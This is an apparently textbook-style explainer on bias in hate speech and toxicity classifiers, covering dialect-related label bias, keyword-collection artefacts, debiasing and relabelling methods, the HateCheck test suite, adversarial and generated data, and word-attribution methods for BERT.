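Suppose a test set has 1,000 AAE tweets and 1,000 white-aligned tweets, with 100 truly toxic tweets in each group. Annotators recognise all the toxic tweets, but they also label 180 harmless AAE tweets and 45 harmless white-aligned tweets as toxic. One classifier reproduces every label, and another judges every tweet correctly.

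| | Reproduces the labels | Judges correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy, AAE | 100% | 82% |
| Measured accuracy, white-aligned | 100% | 95.5% |
| Measured false positive rate, both dialects | 0% | 0% |
| True false positive rate, AAE | 20% | 0% |
| True false positive rate, white-aligned | 5% | 0% |

By the test set's labels, the first classifier is perfect and the second misses 180 of 280 toxic AAE tweets. A developer would choose the first, although it wrongly flags harmless AAE tweets four times as often as other harmless tweets. More test tweets with labels from the same process would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. The true rate is

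P(flagged | harmless, AAE)

and the dataset does not record which tweets are harmless, only which ones annotators considered harmless. To estimate it, a developer needs information from outside those labels, such as judgments by people who know the dialect.

Using the unlabelled collections avoids this circularity but requires assuming that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. Sap and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and add that checking it would require a deep understanding of how communities use profanity.

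### Biased labels or different content

*Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of research on bias in language technology, points out that the meaning of "racial bias" varies across studies of AAE. A higher rate of flags could come from wrong labels or from more insults or swearing in the AAE sample. One way to separate these explanations is to keep the tweets the same and change what annotators know.

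Sap and colleagues did this with 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of crowd workers. The control group saw only the tweet. The second group also saw the detector's estimate of its dialect, and the third read that the author was likely Black, or another race, based on that estimate. The workers judged whether each tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone.

| AAE tweets that workers called offensive | No information | Dialect | Likely race |
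|---|---|---|---|
| To anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| To the worker | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All differences from the control group were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether workers were offended themselves. The wording of the tweets cannot explain these differences, so the labels depended partly on context that annotators normally lack.

It is less clear how much of the change reflects better understanding. The instructions for both informed groups told workers that some words, including the reclaimed n-word and the suffix "-ass", are considered harmless in AAE or among Black speakers. Some workers may have followed this hint or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, warns that information about an author can sometimes reinforce annotators' implicit biases. Even in the group that knew the author's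 likely race, workers thought 30.1% of the AAE tweets could offend someone.

Davidson and colleagues also compared only tweets that contained the same word. The reclaimed n-word appeared in about 2.25% of Black-aligned and 0.15% of white-aligned tweets, and "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively. Among tweets with either word, most of the gaps between the two groups shrank and some reversed. The classifier trained on the 2017 data labeled 57.8% of Black-aligned tweets with the n-word as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of white-aligned ones. But it labeled nearly all the others as offensive, so it flagged almost every tweet with the word regardless of dialect.

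The classifier trained on the 2017 data labelled 22.2% of Black-aligned tweets hateful or offensive, compared with 8.4% of white-aligned ones. Even if a classifier flagged every tweet containing either of these two words, their frequency would account for at most 3.3 percentage points of this 13.8-point gap. At least three quarters of the gap must have other causes, which could include other swear words, harmless features of the dialect, or differences in subject matter.

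The detector complicates this question because it also works from words. If a swear word is more common in Black neighbourhoods, it raises a tweet's AAE probability, and it may also raise the chance of an offensive label. The two would then correlate even if annotators treated AAE grammar and pronunciation fairly. Sap and colleagues tested whether any single word was responsible by removing all tweets that contained it and recalculating the correlations. Almost all of the correlations remained. The exception was the "hateful" label in the 2018 data, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing the reclaimed n-word. This rules out dependence on one word but not on several swear words together.

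Later work has also looked at whether differences in content explain the bias. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found that some topics in the 2018 dataset were closely linked to AAE and unusually likely to be labeled abusive. Annotators may have misread those conversations, or some of them may really have been more hostile. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared six toxicity and sentiment methods on Twitter, YouTube and interview data while controlling for grammar, categories of words and meaning. Most of the methods still showed bias against AAE expressions, so a difference in content is unlikely to be the full explanation.

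*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) argues that a classifier could learn and amplify a link between AAE and abuse even if every label were correct. Selective data collection could create such a link, as it can for group names.

### Annotators' attitudes

Prejudice among annotators may be one source of wrong labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested this by recording people's beliefs as well as their ratings. In the first of two studies, 641 people rated 15 posts: five with anti-Black content, five in AAE without vulgar words, and five with swear words but no AAE. They then answered questions about racism, free speech, tradition, "proper" English and other subjects.

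Participants' beliefs strongly predicted their ratings of the anti-Black posts. People who scored higher on the racist beliefs scale tended to rate these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. The corresponding correlation for the AAE posts was 0.09. The scale therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the AAE posts. None of the beliefs significantly predicted how offensive participants found the AAE posts. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and white participants did not differ significantly in these ratings either.

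The second study, which was closer to ordinary dataset labelling, had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six people rating each post. The AAE posts could contain vulgar words. Conservative participants rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist, and people with traditional values also rated them as more offensive. The association between participants' racist beliefs and their offensiveness ratings fell just short of statistical significance. Conservative participants gave clearly higher racism ratings to AAE posts containing the reclaimed n-word.

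*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites this work as evidence that bias against AAE reflects who does the labelling. The evidence for this is much stronger for anti-Black posts than for AAE, where the associations were weak. Missing context would explain these results better, because it affects prejudiced and unprejudiced annotators alike. This explanation also implies that screening annotators for their beliefs or hiring more Black annotators might do little to improve AAE labels. The evidence is limited, however, because one study used five posts and the other relied on an automatic dialect detector.

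### Debiasing the classifier or relabelling the data

If the labels are hard to correct, a developer could try to train a fair classifier on them anyway. Zhou and colleagues tested this approach with RoBERTa-large on the 2018 dataset. They defined lexical bias as an excessive link between toxicity and three kinds of words: harmless names for minority groups, possibly offensive words for such groups (including reclaimed slurs), and swear words that refer to no group. They defined dialect bias as an excessive link between toxicity and AAE, which they measured with Blodgett and colleagues' detector.

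Their training-time method, LearnedMixin, uses a second, deliberately limited model. To address dialect bias, this model predicts toxicity from the dialect estimate alone. During training, the two models' log-odds are added together:

combined log-odds = z + g·z_b

Here z comes from RoBERTa, z_b comes from the limited model, and g is a learned number that controls how much the limited model counts for a given tweet. After training, the developer discards the limited model and uses RoBERTa alone.

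Suppose the limited model gives an AAE tweet a toxicity probability of 0.8, RoBERTa starts at 0.5, and g is 1. The combined score is 0.8. The error that drives RoBERTa's learning is then 0.2 if the tweet is labelled toxic and 0.8 if it is labelled harmless, whereas without the limited model it would be 0.5 in both cases. RoBERTa therefore learns less from AAE tweets labelled toxic and more from those labelled harmless. But if annotators have mislabelled a harmless tweet as toxic, RoBERTa still learns that it is toxic, only less strongly.

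The team also tried two ways of filtering the training data. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a pretrained model's vectors and discards the examples they predict most easily, on the theory that these are likely to contain artefacts. DataMaps records the probability a model gives each example's label throughout training. Examples are easy if that probability is consistently high, hard if it is consistently low, and ambiguous if it fluctuates. The developer can then train on one of these types. This method selected the easy third that reduced false alarms on harmless group mentions but gave a worse classifier overall. Filtering can remove a mislabelled tweet, but it doesn't identify wrong labels or correct them in the tweets it keeps.

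Zhou and colleagues concluded that these methods had only limited success in preventing biased predictions. They then tried changing the dataset's labels. They gave GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, a few examples of AAE tweets rewritten in white-aligned English and had it translate the dataset's AAE tweets in the same way. If a toxicity classifier classified the translation of a toxic-labelled tweet as harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 11.5%. A RoBERTa model trained on the relabelled data associated AAE with toxicity less strongly, and the team found that relabelling worked better than debiasing a model trained on the original labels.

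Part of that improvement follows from the procedure, because changing toxic labels to harmless ones only for AAE tweets lowers the correlation between AAE and toxicity even if the tweets are poorly chosen. A manual check of 50 relabelled tweets is better evidence. The researchers agreed with 84% of the new labels. At that rate, about 150 of the 954 changes would be wrong, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate. The labels are also synthetic, and a translation can lose the tone or cultural meaning that made the original harmless or hostile. Zhou and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, and it doesn't show how well relabelling by AAE speakers would work.

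They also caution that F1, a common accuracy measure that combines missed toxic tweets with false alarms, is not fully reliable here because the test labels have the same bias, so a model scores lower for correctly accepting a mislabelled greeting. The correction was also smaller than the change Sap and colleagues saw when they gave annotators more information. The share of AAE tweets that workers thought could offend someone fell by 22% when they were told the dialect and by 29% when they were told the author's likely race. The figures are only roughly comparable because the samples and questions differ, but they suggest that the relabelling may have left many doubtful labels in place.

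## Datasets collected by keyword

Correcting the labels would not remove every spurious correlation, because the way researchers find comments can also make harmless words correlate with the toxic label. Abuse is rare on most platforms. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At those rates, a team would have to label between about 33,000 and a million random tweets to find 1,000 abusive ones.

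Most teams collect data where they expect to find abuse. Suppose a team searches for a hashtag that people use to insult female football commentators. The search returns many abusive tweets containing "football" but no ordinary match reports, because those don't use the hashtag. If the harmless tweets come from searches on other subjects, "football" will appear almost only in abuse. The same can happen to the names of people discussed on Facebook pages chosen because their topics attract abuse. Other teams collect comments from known offenders. One Wikipedia dataset, for example, includes extra comments by users who had been blocked for personal attacks. The toxic class then reflects those users' favourite subjects and writing habits.

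### Words that predict abuse

Wiegand and colleagues compared six datasets. The collectors started with roughly random samples and added more abuse for the first three, and used targeted searches for the other three. The last column gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, for FastText, a simple word-based classifier.

| Dataset | Posts | Abusive | Abusive posts with a known abusive word | Macro F1 |
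|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 312,737 | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Tweets, 2018 | 59,357 | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Mixed sources, 2010 | 1,525 | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Mixed sources, 2012 | 3,438 | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Tweets, 2016 | 16,165 | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5 |
| Facebook posts, 2018 | 15,000 | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4 |

The classifier did almost as well on Waseem and Hovy's 2016 tweets as on much easier data, even though more than half of the abusive ones contain no known abusive word. This is unexpected because insults are easier to recognise than sarcasm or stereotypes, so scores should fall as the share of explicit abuse falls.

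To find out why, the team ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI). This compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log₂ [P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label))]

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 tweets, of which 350 are abusive. "Football" appears in 40 tweets, and 38 of those are abusive. The word and the label occur together in 3.8% of the tweets, but if they were unrelated, we would expect 1.4% (0.04 × 0.35). The ratio is 2.71, and its base-2 logarithm, the PMI, is 1.44. In a random sample of tweets, the PMI would probably be close to zero. PMI overrates rare words. A word that appeared once, in an abusive tweet, would have a PMI of 1.51, the highest possible value in this dataset.

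In the 2018 tweets, the ten words with the highest PMI were all swear words, insults or slurs. Two were forms of the reclaimed n-word, as one would expect if annotators misread AAE. In the 2016 tweets, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". Both datasets come from Twitter, so the platform cannot explain the contrast. The other datasets from targeted searches had similar problems. In the 2012 dataset, "Hollywood" and "CBS" were among the most predictive words because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. Almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" in that dataset were in abusive posts. In the Facebook data, common Arabic first names predicted abuse.

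Wiegand and colleagues then tested whether the classifier relied on such words. They trained it on the 2016 tweets and ran it on 500 new, randomly chosen tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, though the team judged at most 5% to be abusive. Deleting 25 harmless topic words from the 2016 dataset lowered the score from 80.5 to 74.7, and deleting the 17 search terms lowered it to 76.3.

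In the same dataset, one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two others wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could do well by recognising these three authors' styles, and other researchers had reported good results on this dataset from models given information about the author.

Testing a classifier on a different dataset exposes such shortcuts because they rarely hold there. Every classifier did worse on data from another collection. The loss was small between the Wikipedia comments and the 2018 tweets. Training on the other dataset lowered the score on the tweets from 87.3 to 85.8, and on the Wikipedia comments from 88.2 to 84.7. But on the 2016 tweets, classifiers trained on other datasets scored only 59.2 to 64.8, compared with 80.5 for the one trained on those tweets. Datasets also differ in what their makers count as abuse, so keyword searches may not explain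 the whole drop. The football test is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on another team's labels.

Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random tweets that contain the suspicious words and limiting the number of posts per author. Adding tweets is similar to what Dixon and colleagues did with harmless Wikipedia text, and it works only for words that somebody has noticed.

### Artefacts across four platforms

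Avoiding keyword searches doesn't stop words for social groups from becoming predictors of hate. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, studied four English hate speech datasets collected by methods other than searching for keywords or users. The posts came from Reddit, Twitter, Gab (a social network where hate speech is frequent) and Stormfront (a white supremacist forum). Between 5% and 11% of the posts in each dataset were hateful. Words for groups still ranked among the strongest predictors of hate, mostly words about race on Stormfront and about religion on Gab. The choice of platform affects which topics appear, so even a random sample of Stormfront will contain many racist posts about Black people.

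Ramponi and Tonelli calculated the PMI between the hateful label and every token in each dataset, using the same word pieces that BERT uses. They set negative values to zero, rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1, applied a logarithm to reduce the skew, and averaged the results over the four platforms. Averaging moves tokens that predict hate on only one or two platforms down the list, such as "RT", the mark of a retweet. Two annotators then sorted the top 200 tokens by whether they were potentially hateful and whether they referred to a minority:

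| | Refers to a minority | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially hateful ("authentic") | Slurs, including reclaimed ones | "hate", "kill", "idiots" |
| Not hateful in itself ("spurious") | "muslim", "women", "gay" | "people", "country", "yeah" |

The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, which rose to 0.83 after they discussed their differences. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The final lists contain 40 spurious identity tokens and 82 other spurious tokens. Some of these choices are debatable. The second list includes "genocide", "murdered" and "illegal", which could easily help a model recognise a threat or an attack on immigrants.

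The team then removed or masked the tokens on one of the lists in the training data before fine-tuning BERT. Removal would turn "Muslims ruin everything" into "ruin everything". Masking replaces each listed token with the same new token, which never appears in the test data. For comparison, the team also trained BERT on only the most ambiguous third of the examples, the kind of filtering that Zhou and colleagues had tried.

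They measured fairness by the false positive rate on harmless posts containing a listed identity term, and robustness by macro F1 on the other three platforms. The table averages the results over all the datasets:

| Training data | F1, same platform | False positives, same platform | F1, other platforms | False positives, other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.6 | 17.4% | 64.0 | 23.6% |
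| Ambiguous third only | 71.5 | 18.5% | 62.9 | 26.0% |
| Other spurious tokens removed | 72.7 | 18.0% | 63.9 | 25.6% |
| Other spurious tokens masked | 72.8 | 16.5% | 63.9 | 23.2% |
| Identity tokens removed | 72.0 | 13.3% | 62.6 | 17.2% |
| Identity tokens masked | 72.3 | 9.1% | 62.0 | 11.8% |

Masking identity tokens halved the false positives on other platforms and lowered F1 by about two points. Results for individual pairs of platforms varied more. BERT trained on Twitter wrongly flagged 40.2% of the harmless Stormfront posts with identity terms. Masking reduced this to 11.6% but also lowered F1 from 67.7 to 63.1.

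Ramponi and Tonelli suspect that masking works better than removal because, when a word is removed, the classifier learns to predict from the neighbouring words instead. A marker in the gap would keep the predictive information in one place. The lower F1 is unsurprising, given attacks like the earlier example about voting. The gain in fairness may be smaller for groups missing from the list, such as disabled people.

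Removing or masking the tokens that don't refer to groups left F1 on other platforms almost unchanged, although these tokens were expected to matter most for robustness. The lists may have contained too many useful words, or the harmful correlations may involve more than single tokens. Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, searched nine datasets automatically and found evidence for the second explanation. Identity words predicted hate in almost all of the datasets, while sentence patterns such as "The wall is", common in arguments about the US border, were specific to particular datasets.

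### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests how hate speech classifiers handle particular kinds of sentence, whereas a word list can only show what might go wrong. To design it, the team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee complained that moderation systems catch people who quote hateful posts to object to them. Of the 59 abilities they first listed, the team kept 29 that they could test with short English sentences whose labels nobody would seriously dispute. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

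Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, such as threats, slurs and insults with altered spelling. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from "I hate immigrants". The team wrote 460 templates and filled most of them with names for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They wrote another 406 sentences individually. Five trained annotators checked each of the 3,901 sentences, with near-perfect agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93). The team dropped 22 sentences on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with all other sentences from the same templates. This left 3,728 sentences, 69% of them hateful.

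Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the 2017 and 2018 tweet datasets from the previous section, treating every label except hate speech as harmless. They also tested Perspective API's identity attack score in December 2020, with a threshold of 50%. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each classifier judged correctly:

| Test | Sentences | BERT, 2017 data | BERT, 2018 data | Perspective |
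|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 133 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 141 | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
| Neutral mentions of a group | 126 | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| Positive mentions of a group | 189 | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| All harmless sentences | 1,165 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 |
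| All hateful sentences | 2,563 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 |

These scores are for systems from 2020 and are weak evidence about current ones, but they separate faults that a single accuracy figure would hide. Perspective handled most neutral mentions of groups correctly but almost always misjudged negated hate, so the hostile phrase, rather than the group's name, probably caused those errors. The BERT model trained on the 2017 data flagged even neutral mentions about four times out of five.

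All three classifiers judged 98% to 100% of harmless swearing correctly, so none was simply reacting to bad language. This was easy for the BERT models, though, because their training data counted merely offensive tweets as harmless. That choice may also explain why the model trained on the 2017 data accepted 17 of 19 sentences with the reclaimed n-word, while the other two classifiers flagged all 19. However, the same model flagged every reclaimed use of "queer".

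A high score on the harmless sentences doesn't show that a classifier can detect hate. SiftNinja, a commercial service that the team tested in January 2021, made no mistakes on neutral and positive mentions of groups but caught only 9% of the hateful sentences.

Röttger and colleagues warn that success on HateCheck shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness. Failures on the test should be interpreted as cautiously as failures on HANS, since most HateCheck sentences come from short templates. Hateful examples made up only 5% to 6% of the data, so the team gave them extra weight when fine-tuning BERT, which probably made false alarms more common.

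*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages but left out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applied the same kind of tests to a chatbot.

### Adding hard examples

If a classifier fails on negated hate, a developer can write more examples of it and train on them. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) did this systematically with 20 trained annotators. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on 468,928 examples from eleven existing datasets. The annotators then wrote hateful and harmless texts to fool the model, and the team trained a new model with these texts for the next round. From the second round on, half of the new texts were small edits that reversed the label of another text. For example, an annotator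 might replace "black people" with "the local council" or negate an attack.

After four rounds the team had 41,255 examples, 54% of them hateful. Annotators fooled the first model with 54.7% of their texts and the last with 27.7%, even though they had become more skilled. Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95%, and the final model did about equally well on hateful and harmless sentences.

The second figure probably exaggerates the improvement. In the second round, the annotators worked from a list of known weaknesses much like those that HateCheck tests, and two of the researchers had also worked on HateCheck. The team found only 21 sentences that matched HateCheck sentences apart from capitals and punctuation, but the final model's training data included the second-round data a hundred times. Judging by the dataset sizes, those copies would make up more than half of its training examples.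 The model's macro F1 was only 76 on the hardest new texts, which came from the fourth round.

Writing examples by hand created new artefacts. To cover many groups quickly, some annotators reused sentences and changed only the group, which gave the model an easy pattern to learn. Vidgen and colleagues banned such templates after the second round. The model also learned the habits of individual annotators. Its performance dropped substantially on texts by annotators whose work was not in the training data, so the team used such texts for about half of every later test set.

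A drawback of the small edits is that they can teach a model that a group's name matters to the label. If replacing "black people" with "the local council" turns a hateful sentence into a non-hateful one, the group's name is the only difference between the two. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested this with two BERT models, one trained on Vidgen and colleagues' original texts and the other on a roughly equal mix of originals and edits.

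| | Originals only | With edits |
|---|---|---|
| Real tweets with identity terms: false positive rate | 36% | 43% |
| Real tweets with identity terms: share of hate missed | 44% | 24% |
| HateCheck: false positive rate | 24% | 8% |
| HateCheck: share of hate missed | 35% | 13% |

On real tweets, the edits helped the model find much more hate but also made it flag more harmless mentions of groups. On HateCheck, both kinds of error fell. A developer who checked only HateCheck would conclude that the edits had reduced the bias, when they had increased it on these tweets. Sen and colleagues found that edits to identity words tended to cause the most false alarms, and they recommend mixing them with other kinds of edits, such as added negations. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out that automatically swapping one group for another can produce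 sentences nobody would write, which add noise to training and can mislead fairness tests.

Language models can produce examples far more cheaply than people can. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021) reports that adding large amounts of generated hate speech improved detection on unfamiliar data, sometimes more than adding related human-labelled datasets did. For *ToxiGen* (2022), Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, with roughly equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones for each group. In principle, this removes the correlation between a group's name and the label. About 98% of the statements contain no swear words or slurs, so a classifier cannot rely on those either. For about 5% of the dataset, the team used an existing classifier's scores to steer GPT-3 towards statements that the classifier would misjudge.

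ToxiGen fine-tuned two existing classifiers, based on BERT and RoBERTa, on equal samples of statements that GPT-3 generated with and without steering. On three human-written datasets, AUC rose from 0.47–0.65 to 0.54–0.71. On ToxiGen's own test statements, it rose from 0.57 to 0.96 for one classifier and 0.93 for the other. This gain may be larger partly because the classifiers learned how GPT-3 writes.

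The labels are a bigger concern, because each training statement is labeled toxic or harmless according to the examples in its prompt. Hartvigsen and colleagues had people rate new statements from 125 prompts. Of the ordinary statements, 95.2% of those from harmless prompts were rated harmless, but only 67.7% of those from toxic prompts were rated toxic. Of the steered statements from toxic prompts, 40.3% were rated toxic.

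If the rates for ordinary statements hold for the whole dataset, about 95 statements with the harmless label and 32 with the toxic label are not toxic out of every 200, half from each kind of prompt. Roughly a quarter of the non-toxic statements would then be labeled toxic, and nearly all of these mislabeled statements are about a minority group. Training on them could teach a classifier the error the dataset is meant to correct. The sample is small, so the true share could be quite different. A developer can measure it by having people label a few hundred statements before training on the rest.

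## Which words drive a fine-tuned BERT classifier

A classifier that flags "We are a group of Muslims" has made an obvious mistake, but a developer can't tell from the score which words caused it. In a logistic regression on words, every word has a fixed weight that the developer can look up. BERT has no fixed weight for each word, because each word changes the vectors of the words around it, so the effect of "Muslims" depends on the rest of the sentence. Researchers have tried to find the responsible words by examining BERT's attention weights and internal vectors, and by removing words and measuring how the score changes.

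### Attention weights

In each layer, BERT builds a new vector for every token from a weighted average over all the tokens in the text. The weights, called attention weights, add up to 1. Even if 60% of the attention weight for the special marker at the front of a comment, whose final vector determines the score, is on "Muslims", that word may not have caused most of the score. The weight doesn't show what later layers do with the information, and after a few layers the vector for "Muslims" also contains information about the neighbouring words.

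*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights often had no correlation with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much a tiny change to a word's vector would change the output. It also found that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and concluded that attention is only a noisy guide to what matters.

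Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can be a plausible explanation without being a faithful one, according to the survey *Attention in Natural Language Processing* (2019). A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter's own experiments also support some of the criticism. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that when they gave every word the same weight, the models did about as well as before on some datasets, so attention weights can hardly explain the predictions there.

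*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) takes the middle position that attention weights agree with other measures of importance only where attention is essential to the prediction. According to the review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), attention was a reliable guide to importance in tasks that compare two texts but not in single-text tasks such as toxicity classification, so this position is little help for moderation. Much of the debate concerns older recurrent networks and doesn't settle the matter for BERT, but BERT's many layers of attention give little reason to expect its weights to be easier to interpret.

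### Removing a word

A more direct test, called occlusion, replaces a word with a blank and measures the change in the score. Because this changes the model's input, it measures a real effect on the output, but that effect depends on the rest of the sentence. In a review that calls a film "not interesting", removing "interesting" makes the text less negative, so "interesting" counts as a negative word under occlusion.

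Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, designed sampling and occlusion (SOC) to measure a word's effect independently of its neighbours. To find the importance of "Muslims" in a comment, the program takes these steps:

1. It hides the words around "Muslims", up to a chosen distance. Jin and colleagues used ten words.
2. A language model fills the hidden positions with likely words. Repeating this gives K versions of the comment, 20 in their experiments.
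3. The classifier scores each version twice, once with "Muslims" and once with a blank in its place.
4. The program averages the differences.

φ(w) = (1/K) Σ [s(version k) − s(version k without w)]

For a hate speech classifier, s can be the log-odds of hate. If there were three versions, and blanking "Muslims" lowered the log-odds by 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, the word's importance would be the average, 1.5. The word would then multiply the odds of hate by about 4.5 on average, regardless of the words around it.

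Jin and colleagues compared SOC's importance scores for a BERT model of film reviews with the word weights of a simple linear classifier. The correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.22 for plain occlusion. This suggests that SOC gives reasonable estimates of which words matter in general, but agreement with a different model doesn't prove that the scores reflect how BERT makes its predictions.

### BERT on Gab and Stormfront

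Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) applied SOC to hate speech classifiers in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. They fine-tuned BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, 2,027 of them hateful, and separately on 7,896 sentences from Stormfront, 1,059 of them hateful. They also trained a logistic regression on the Gab posts and picked 25 group terms, including "muslim", "black" and "homosexual", from the words with the highest weights.

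SOC showed that BERT had learned similar associations. The 20 words with the highest average importance on the Gab test posts included many slurs, but also "jews", "muslim", "islam", "mosques", "mexican" and "homosexuality". They also included "niro" and "nitrous", which someone compiling a list of suspicious words by hand would probably miss. Both begin with the same two letters as the n-word, and BERT splits rare words into pieces, so the model may have been reacting to a shared piece.

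To find out whether these associations cause false alarms, the team collected 12,500 New York Times articles, 500 for each of the 25 terms. They assumed that the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations. BERT trained on Gab flagged 22% of them, including one with a sentence about ethnic hatred that was "black against black". The Stormfront model flagged 8% of the 5,000 articles collected for the ten terms that also predicted hate in that dataset.

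Newspaper articles differ from Gab posts in many ways, and the team had no comparison set of articles without group terms, so some of the false alarms could have other causes. In a second experiment, Kennedy and colleagues deleted the 25 terms from both the training and the test texts, and the Gab model's false alarms fell to 10%. The terms therefore probably caused about half of the original errors. But the model also detected fewer of the hateful posts, 60% instead of 67%.

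The team's own remedy keeps the words but penalises their importance during training:

loss = classification loss + α Σ φ(w)²

The sum covers the listed group terms in the post, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, a term with an importance of 1.5 adds 2.25 to the loss, about as much as giving a hateful post a score of 0.1. Training can avoid this cost by making the score depend less on the term alone and more on the words around it. The table shows averages over ten training runs, with false alarms on the New York Times articles:

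| BERT version | F1, Gab | False alarms, Gab model | F1, Stormfront | False alarms, Stormfront model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.9 | 22.2% | 55.4 | 7.7% |
| Terms deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% | 54.6 | 7.5% |
| Plain occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 10.6% | 53.8 | 4.6% |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% | 55.6 | 6.1% |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9% | 55.0 | 4.6% |

On Gab, the stronger SOC penalty removed as many false alarms as deleting the terms, while F1 fell by only about one point. The weaker penalty appeared to raise F1, but this could be chance, since results for standard training had a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the SOC penalty works better than deleting the terms for detecting hate because it applies only to the effect a term has regardless of context. The model can still learn that a term matters in combination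 with particular words, as in "Muslims should not be allowed to vote".

After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell by 1,855 places in the ranking of important words, while "poisoned", "infection" and "destroys" moved into the top 20. The fall of the group terms is weak evidence that the penalty worked, because the training reduced the same quantity used to rank the words. The drop in false alarms is much better evidence, although the articles contain the same terms the penalty covers. Some of the new words look no more reasonable than the old ones; "stayed", for example, rose by 5,606 places.

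Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021), in *SS-BERT*, object that methods of this kind discard useful evidence, since group terms are sometimes essential to the prediction. On four datasets, they found that among the comments with group terms that BERT flagged as toxic, the harmless ones tended to be less subjective than the toxic ones. For example, BERT wrongly flagged "men and women are segregated in mosques". They therefore gave their classifier two additional inputs, a subjectivity score and whether the comment contains a group term. They report that it beat standard BERT by up to 2.43% in F1 and the SOC penalty by up to 1.91%. An obvious weakness of the approach is that people can also express hatred as factual claims.

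### Necessity and sufficiency

A single importance score can't show whether a group term is one needed part of an attack or enough to trigger a flag by itself. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, therefore give each word two scores. Joshi and colleagues' similar probabilities, described earlier, concern a text's true label, while these concern a classifier's prediction:

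- Necessity is the probability that a hateful prediction changes when something else replaces the word.
- Sufficiency is the probability that a harmless prediction becomes hateful when the word is put into the text.

A perfect hate speech classifier would give "women" high necessity in "I hate women", because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It would give the word low sufficiency, because most sentences that mention women are harmless.

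To estimate necessity, the program masks "women", sometimes along with other words, and a language model fills the gaps, producing sentences like "I hate surprises". If the classifier no longer flags eight out of ten versions, the necessity is about 0.8. To estimate sufficiency, the program keeps "women" and replaces other words. If the classifier still flags three out of ten versions, the sufficiency is about 0.3. The program actually uses about 100 versions per word. It gives more weight to versions with fewer changes when calculating necessity, and measures sufficiency against a baseline.

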